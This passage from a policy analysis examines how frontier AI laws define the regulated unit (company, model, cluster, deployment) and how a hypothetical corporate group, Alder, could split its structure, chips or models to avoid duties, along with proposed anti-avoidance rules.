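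The answer would matter most for a rich group with a small provider. Suppose the group's turnover is €50 billion and the provider's is €100 million. The maximum fine is €15 million if only the provider's turnover counts and €1.5 billion if the group's does.

The rest of the group would not have to pay, even if the larger figure were used. Competition law can make a parent liable for its subsidiary's fine, but the GDPR uses the concept of an undertaking only to help set the amount. An AI law that copied only the GDPR's calculation could lead to a very large fine on a subsidiary with no money to pay it.

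### Can companies choose their regulator?

The one-stop-shop spares companies from dealing with more than two dozen national regulators over the same conduct. It also gives those regulators a way to settle disputes. The lead authority sends its draft decision to the others, which can object, and the EDPB can then issue a binding decision.

Critics object that companies can get a lenient or slow regulator by choosing where to put their European headquarters. Many of the largest American technology companies chose Ireland, partly for its low taxes. noyb's *€50 million fine for Google confirmed by French Court* compares the Irish and French regulators. The Irish regulator took more than 18 months to report on complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, while the French one, the CNIL, reported on Google within five months and reached a decision within eight. The privacy group noyb brought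 one of the complaints against Google, so it is not neutral. The CNIL also did not have to agree its decision with other regulators, which saved time.

Ireland's regulator later issued the largest fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, but it had not proposed any fine and imposed one because the EDPB required it. Critics therefore had reason to worry about the lead authority, although the system could correct its decision. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, an EU court confirmed in January 2025 that the EDPB can also require a lead authority to broaden an investigation.

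National regulators can sometimes act under other laws. In December 2020 the CNIL fined Google's American and Irish companies a total of €100 million for putting advertising cookies on people's computers without consent. It used French cookie rules, which fall outside the one-stop-shop. The Council of State upheld the fine, as IAPP's *French Council of State validates CNIL fines against Google for cookie violations* (2022) reports.

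The EU adopted a further reform in late 2025. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. The deadlines apply only from April 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they will speed up enforcement.

The AI Act avoids much of this problem by giving the European Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. A developer can't get a different regulator by moving its European office from Paris to Dublin. But if the Commission is slow or lenient, no national regulator can enforce those rules instead.

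### Who decides at Alder?

A functional test for AI would be based on who decides how to train, release and change a model. The AI Act's definition of a provider is only partly functional. It depends on who actually develops the model, but also on whose name is on the product, which a corporate group can choose.

Suppose the staff of Alder Research choose the training data and methods, the board of Alder Holdings decides whether and when to release each model, and Alder Apps decides on the final fine-tuning.

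| Company | What it decides | Likely responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Research | How to train the flagship | Training |
| Alder Holdings | Whether and when to release it | Release |
| Alder Apps | How to fine-tune it for customers | That change, jointly with Research if they plan it together |
| Alder Hosting and Alder Compute | How to run the servers and chips | Limited duties, like a processor's |
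| Alder IP | Nothing, if it only signs licences as instructed | None |

New York's law puts all these duties on Alder Research, even though its parent, Alder Holdings, controls the release. Under a functional test, Holdings would have its own duty to make sure the model was safe to release. A regulator could enforce that duty without piercing the corporate veil. If the board merely approved whatever Research recommended, a court might find the two companies made the decision jointly.

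The test would also help with some arrangements between unrelated companies. If Alder and Cedar planned a training run together, they would be jointly responsible for it even without a formal partnership. They would not be jointly responsible if Cedar published its weights and Alder later trained them further without consulting Cedar. Elm, which bought the flagship's weights outright, would become responsible for how it released or changed the model, which would fill a gap in New York's law. But a functional test only identifies who has the duties, so the law would still need a trigger.

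Fir, the thinly funded company that licenses the flagship, is a harder case. JD Supra notes that joint control requires more than a shared financial benefit, so earning a fee would not by itself make Alder responsible for Fir's service. This differs from the economic test in lending, which looks at who gains or loses most. Alder would probably share responsibility if Fir needed Alder's approval to launch or change its service, because that would show that they made the decisions together.

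In cases that fall between these, companies may not know who is responsible until a court rules. *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how a technology provider's influence affects who is a controller, especially when one side has much more power. For example, Fir might choose its own customers and prices while Alder's API settings determine nearly everything the model can do. Companies can also disguise who made a decision, for example by having one subsidiary's board formally approve what another subsidiary has already decided. A regulator would therefore need access to internal messages as well as board minutes.

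The delays can be long. The Council of State did not settle who made the decisions at Google until 17 months after the fine. *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports that a Berlin court reduced that company's fine to €900,000 in June 2026, nine years after the regulator first inspected it, although that dispute was mainly about the conditions for a fine.

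The EU has a partial remedy for AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission urgently order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the first evidence points to a breach. The Commission would still have to make an early judgement about whether the provider was Alder Research or Alder Hosting, but it could try to stop the release without waiting years for a court to decide which of them was responsible.

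## Which anti-avoidance rules and combinations of units would work for frontier AI?

An urgent order can delay a release while lawyers argue about who is responsible, but careful drafting can prevent many of those arguments. The table applies four simple laws, one for each regulated unit, to Alder's main avoidance moves and shows where each law needs support. The company law covers groups with more than $500 million in revenue, and the model law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The cluster law covers linked chips that can perform 10^20 operations a second, and the deployment law covers anyone who offers a model to the public.

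| What Alder does | Company | Model | Cluster | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells Apps for a $150 million annual licence fee | Escapes after a delay | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sells the flagship's weights to Elm | Elm escapes if its revenue is low | Covered, if duties pass to Elm | Elm escapes | Elm is covered |
| Shares the training run with Cedar | Alder is covered, Cedar only if it earns enough | Covered, if the law names a duty-holder | Covered | Covered |
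| Cuts the link between its two buildings | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Covered |
| Builds 20 specialist models | Covered | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
| Distils the flagship into a smaller model | Covered | Smaller model escapes | Covered | Covered |
| Uses a new model only internally | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| Licenses the flagship to Fir | Alder is covered, Fir escapes | Covered | Covered only during training | Fir is covered but can't pay |

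No single move avoids all four laws, but Alder can combine moves. If it divided its 120,000 chips into 20 unlinked groups of 6,000 and trained one specialist model on each group, all 20 models would be ready in about 43 days, and neither the model law nor the cluster law would apply. If Alder also sold Apps and used the specialists only internally, it would avoid all four laws but lose a lot of money. Birch, the laboratory with no revenue and no public product, would lose much less because it is already outside the company and deployment laws.

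A law that covers more units therefore still needs rules for companies that divide their work or pass it to others.

### Counting a group's computing power

New York's law adds up the revenue of affiliates but not their training compute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July, has the same gap. It combines affiliates' revenue and AI spending, but an "entity" becomes a frontier developer only through its own training. Alder could create a second research subsidiary and split the flagship's training equally between the two. New York could probably treat them as a group acting in concert, but the federal bill's definition doesn't include that phrase.

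The bill's definition of an affiliate has another flaw. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, as Alder Holdings does. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but Congress could fix it with two or three words.

A legislature can deal with the split training run by adding up everything a group's companies do to the same model. This adds little burden, because it covers only groups that have trained a frontier model. Adding up all of a group's models would also cover the 20 specialists, but it would cover many more companies too, because about 8,000 chips like Alder's, training all year at 40 percent of top speed, perform 10^26 operations. Companies use clusters of that size for recommendation systems and biology as well as for chatbots.

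Excluding models that are not general-purpose would spare those companies, but Alder would then argue that each specialist model was too narrow to count. A better rule would count models together when a developer trains them under one plan to work as one product. Distilled models need their own rule. Maldonado notes that New York's original text covered them, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

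Regulators would also need reliable figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes company-wide compute accounts, designed to check whether AI companies had kept a promise to slow down. A company would record who ran each computing job, when, on which chips and for how many hours. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In one example, research to make models more capable takes 64 percent of the computing and serving customers takes 19 percent.

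Such accounts would show how much a company trains without anyone deciding where one model ends and the next begins. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use computing outside the accounts, or that label capabilities research as something else. Alder could, for example, pay Cedar to run experiments on Cedar's chips. Reports from cluster operators would help expose this, because Cedar's records would show who the work was for.

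Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from two thirds of its computing to a fifth. It is less reassuring for a law with a fixed threshold, because 6 percent of a year's work on Alder's cluster is about 9×10^25 operations, nearly enough to train an unreported frontier model.

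### Partners, buyers and licensees

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, already used the phrase "acting in concert". The phrase helps when unrelated companies, such as Alder and Cedar, share a training run, but it has no obvious limit. Alder cooperates in some sense with a university that gives it a dataset, a landlord that reserves chips for the run and a fund that pays for the run. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities, but a joint project with a company might not qualify.

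A narrower definition could cover people who agree to contribute computing power to train the same weights or to share control of the result. It could expressly exclude those who only sell chips, lend money or publish research. This would leave far fewer companies unsure whether they were covered.

To cover Elm, which buys the flagship outright, duties have to transfer with the weights. New York's 2025 print tried this, but a seller could defeat the rule by keeping a minor right. It would be safer to give the duties to whoever can decide how to release or change the model. Alder would also have to hand over its test results and a description of the training, because Elm couldn't reconstruct them. The rule would need exceptions for cloud companies and auditors that only hold a copy, and for people who download published weights, since a single open release could otherwise put the duties on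 thousands of them.

SB 1047 also moved responsibility to companies that changed a model heavily. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new one. If Elm trained the flagship further with 5×10^25 operations, it would spend about $69 million and meet this test, but not the European Commission's one-third test. Elm could also apply the Californian figure without knowing how much compute Alder had used.

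SB 1047's drafting mishandled smaller changes to a model. A developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, including exact copies, but a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill let someone take a copy out of the developer's duties by fine-tuning it cheaply, for example to remove its safeguards.

A law can make the developer, Alder, answerable when a licensee like Fir has only $1 million in assets. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models and derivatives from causing or materially enabling disasters. It also voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill onto someone in exchange for access to the model, so Alder could not have made Fir accept that liability as a condition of the licence. Unlike Fir, Alder has a lot to lose, so it would have good reason to insist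 on the $200,000 of monitoring that Fir would rather skip.

However, a developer that is liable for its licensees' conduct may refuse to deal with small licensees. It may also stop publishing weights, since it can't supervise people who download them. A legislature could reduce this risk by limiting the developer's liability if the licensee carries enough insurance.

### Clauses about purpose

Some laws target avoidance directly. SB 1047 directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" when affiliates had set up their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate a penalty or other remedy. New York's 2025 print contained the same test.

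If Alder had put its research into an empty company to protect the group from fines, this clause could have let a court collect from Alder Holdings. It would not have affected the sale of Apps if Alder had a sound commercial reason for selling. It also would not have applied to Elm, which is not an affiliate, or to a group that had arranged to have no duties.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has a clause that applies earlier. The Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A platform normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around these numbers. Under the same article, the European Commission can still designate a company that does so.

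Apple argued in 2023 that it ran five app stores, one each for iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and televisions, and that only the iPhone store was large enough for the law to cover. The Commission decided that they were a single service because they all served the same purpose of connecting app developers with users. It did not have to show that Apple had divided the store to avoid the law. Apple challenged the decision in court. In 2024 the Commission also designated the iPad's operating system, even though it fell short of the user threshold.

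The Apple case suggests that a sensible definition of the unit can prevent more avoidance than a clause about motives. Alder's 20 specialists would count as one model if they served one purpose under one plan, regardless of why Alder built them. Motive is also hard to prove, which is why American and British tax authorities came to rely on it less.

A purpose clause is still useful against schemes that nobody foresaw, as long as it can bring a company within the law and not just increase its liability. But it would make the law less predictable for honest companies. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving companies binding answers in advance, as many tax authorities do. Alder could then ask, before signing the contract, whether the sale of Apps would change its duties.

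### What a regulator can see and decide

Most of these rules depend on knowing how a corporate group is structured. The FRONTIER Act copies New York's rules on naming owners, but it raises the daily penalty to $10,000 and requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year instead of every two years.

Neither version requires a list of subsidiaries. A regulator would learn more from a chart of which companies hold the weights, run the chips and sell access than from a list of shareholders. The chart would cost Alder very little to prepare, but the regulator would have to keep it confidential because it would help anyone who wanted to steal the weights. An investor with 5 percent of the shares may have no say in the company, so the law should make clear that being on the shareholder list doesn't create any duties.

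Even with full information, a regulator can't do much about a dangerous developer that meets no threshold, unless it can designate developers by name. The FRONTIER Act gives the responsible official much less power than that, allowing them to raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from an overzealous regulator, but Kaplan's figures for the Claude models suggest that the compute threshold may already be too high.

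Maldonado would instead have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would be more flexible than a number in a statute, but developers would have less notice of what it would cover next year.

Officials can misuse this discretion, for example by designating a company that had criticised the government and sparing its rival. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, and its request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, amounted to de facto licensing. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for such decisions.

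ARI's blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes an emergency power to order a developer to stop. Only senior officials in offices named by statute could use it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period.

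Designation is less urgent, so it could have a slower procedure, with published criteria, written reasons and an appeal. The duties should apply during the appeal, as they do in EU disputes over systemic risk.

### How the federal proposals define their unit

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company would have duties as a frontier developer only if it had both a frontier model and more than $50 million in annual group revenue. The state laws have no such minimum, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Birch would therefore have had fewer duties under the draft than it has in California.

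The FRONTIER Act followed in July with six sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July. The bill drops the revenue minimum for basic duties and changes the test for heavier ones.

| Proposal | Basic duties | Heavier duties | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Model above 10^26 operations and group revenue above $50 million a year | Group revenue above $500 million a year | No duties |
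| FRONTIER Act | Model above 10^26 operations | Over three years, group revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Basic duties |
| ARI's blueprint | Model of at least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year spent on training | No separate level | All duties |

The FRONTIER Act's test works well for Alder's sale of Apps. The licence fee alone would keep the group's revenue above $50 million, so Alder Research would stay a large developer as long as the group spent an average of about $333 million a year on AI. The bill also checks each developer's status every month, which avoids New York's wait until January. But a developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large, so Birch would escape the heavier duties despite spending $1.2 billion in a year, unless it earned more than $50 million in three years.

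Unlike the state laws, the bill would at least expose Birch to real penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that state attorneys general who choose to receive the reports could also enforce this. The bill adds a third level for groups with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These groups would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work, including their internal use of models, at least every six months.

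The bill could also reopen a gap that New York has mostly closed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. If the bill also overrode New York's definition of a person, two developers that shared a training run would be more likely to escape regulation.

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would turn the main parts of the state laws into federal law and then override the states. It would require "large frontier developers" to pay for annual audits, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that it doesn't define the threshold for that category. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that start-ups would reach as they entered the frontier, so the choice of threshold could determine whether the plan protects competition.

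Anthropic published a framework eight days later that puts more weight on the model and its deployment. Khan compares it to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would evaluate models before release but could not block them.

ARI's spending test would cover Birch, whose training run cost about $208 million. Birch could not avoid coverage by keeping its model private, because ARI's definition of deployment includes internal use. But ARI, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act all define a developer as someone who has trained or begun training a model, so none of them would cover Elm.

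More texts are likely. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) announces another plan, from three members of the House. Their outline will need the same definitions before anyone can apply it to a company.

### Any one of several triggers

Most of these proposals require a developer to meet several tests at once, so a company can escape by failing one. A legislature could do the opposite and cover any group that meets at least one. Suppose a law covered a group if it did any of the following:

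- trained a model, or a set of models under one plan, with more than 10^26 operations
- spent at least $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI research
- acquired control of a model above the compute line
- received a designation from the regulator

The whole group would then have to manage its risks, and its top company would be answerable if a subsidiary failed. Revenue is not on the list because a revenue test alone would cover every large supermarket chain.

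This design stops nearly all of Alder's moves. Selling Apps changes nothing, because the group trained the flagship. The 20 specialists count as one set, with 1.8×10^26 operations in total. Elm has duties as soon as it buys the weights. Birch meets the spending test even if it trains only small models on scattered chips. Fir meets no trigger, so the law would still need to make Alder answerable for its licensees.

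A broad rule on acting in concert would impose heavy duties on some organisations unsuited to them. If a university contributed one percent of the computing for Alder's training run, the rule could make the whole university, including its hospital, part of a covered group. The law could exempt academic partners unless they help decide how to release the model.

Passive investors raise a similar problem. Under a banking-style test of control, a pension fund with a quarter of Birch's votes would belong to Birch's group, along with every other company that the fund controlled. One solution is to limit the group to the top company that directs the AI work and the companies it controls. Investors above that company would have to answer the regulator's questions but would not have to write safety frameworks.

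Maldonado describes unnecessary coverage as a compliance tax, and the objection has some merit here. A company that met only the spending test would have the same duties as one with millions of users. Companies would also have to track several thresholds, though most would be so far below all of them that a quick check would be enough.

### A separate unit for each duty

The other approach is to choose the unit that suits each duty. SB 1047 went some way towards this by putting safety duties on developers of covered models and customer checks on cluster operators. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created a single office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing. A fuller version might look like this for Alder:

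| Duty | Unit | Who has it at Alder | After a sale to Elm or a licence to Fir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect secrets, vet staff and oversee internal use | Company | Alder Holdings, for the group | Stays with Alder |
| Test before release and after major changes | Model | Alder Research | Passes to Elm, but not to Fir |
| Report location and largest customers | Cluster | Alder Compute | Stays with Alder Compute |
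| Monitor misuse and handle complaints | Deployment | Alder Apps and Alder Hosting | Elm or Fir has it for its own service |

This is fairer to borderline organisations. A social network that uses 100,000 chips to recommend videos would only have to report its cluster. A university that trained a frontier model would have to test it, but would not have to reorganise its hospital. Owning half of Alder Compute would not by itself give an infrastructure fund any duties. Birch would have to protect its secrets and test its model, but it would not need a complaints department because it has no customers.

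A company can still escape a duty by staying outside the unit it applies to. If Alder trained the 20 specialists on 20 unlinked groups of chips, it could avoid both the testing duty and the cluster report. Alder Holdings would still have its company-wide duties, so the law should use them to reveal what the other units miss. Company-wide compute accounts would help by showing the regulator that Alder had used 1.8×10^26 operations, even if they did not show what for. The regulator could then order it to test the specialists as one model.

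Dividing duties can also separate the company that notices a problem from the one that can fix it. Suppose Fir's users find a way to get the model to help carry out a cyberattack. Fir can see their requests, but only Alder Research can retrain the model. The law would have to require Fir to report the problem to Alder Research, and require Alder Research to act on the report. The investigations of Grok showed the difficulties that arise when a regulator has power over the platform but not the developer.

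Duties could also overlap. If someone stole the flagship's weights from a server, Research, Hosting and Compute might each have to report the theft. One report should count for all of them, as long as it names every company involved. If several regulators enforced the duties, one of them would need to see all the reports, or each might miss the pattern, as happened with BCCI.

A default rule would settle most disputes over who has a duty. Alder Holdings could hold every duty in the group until the regulator accepted another company as the duty-holder. If Alder sold the weights to Elm, Alder would keep the testing duty until Elm had registered and shown that it could do the work. This might delay some sales by a few weeks, but somebody would always be responsible for the model.

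A legislature could also combine the two designs, using the list of triggers to decide who must register and the separate units to decide what each company must do. Broad triggers do much less harm if they require only a form at first. A rule covering every group that trains models of any kind with 8,000 chips would be excessive if it required annual audits, but reasonable if a biology company could explain in two pages that it used its chips to model proteins and then had to do nothing more until its work changed.
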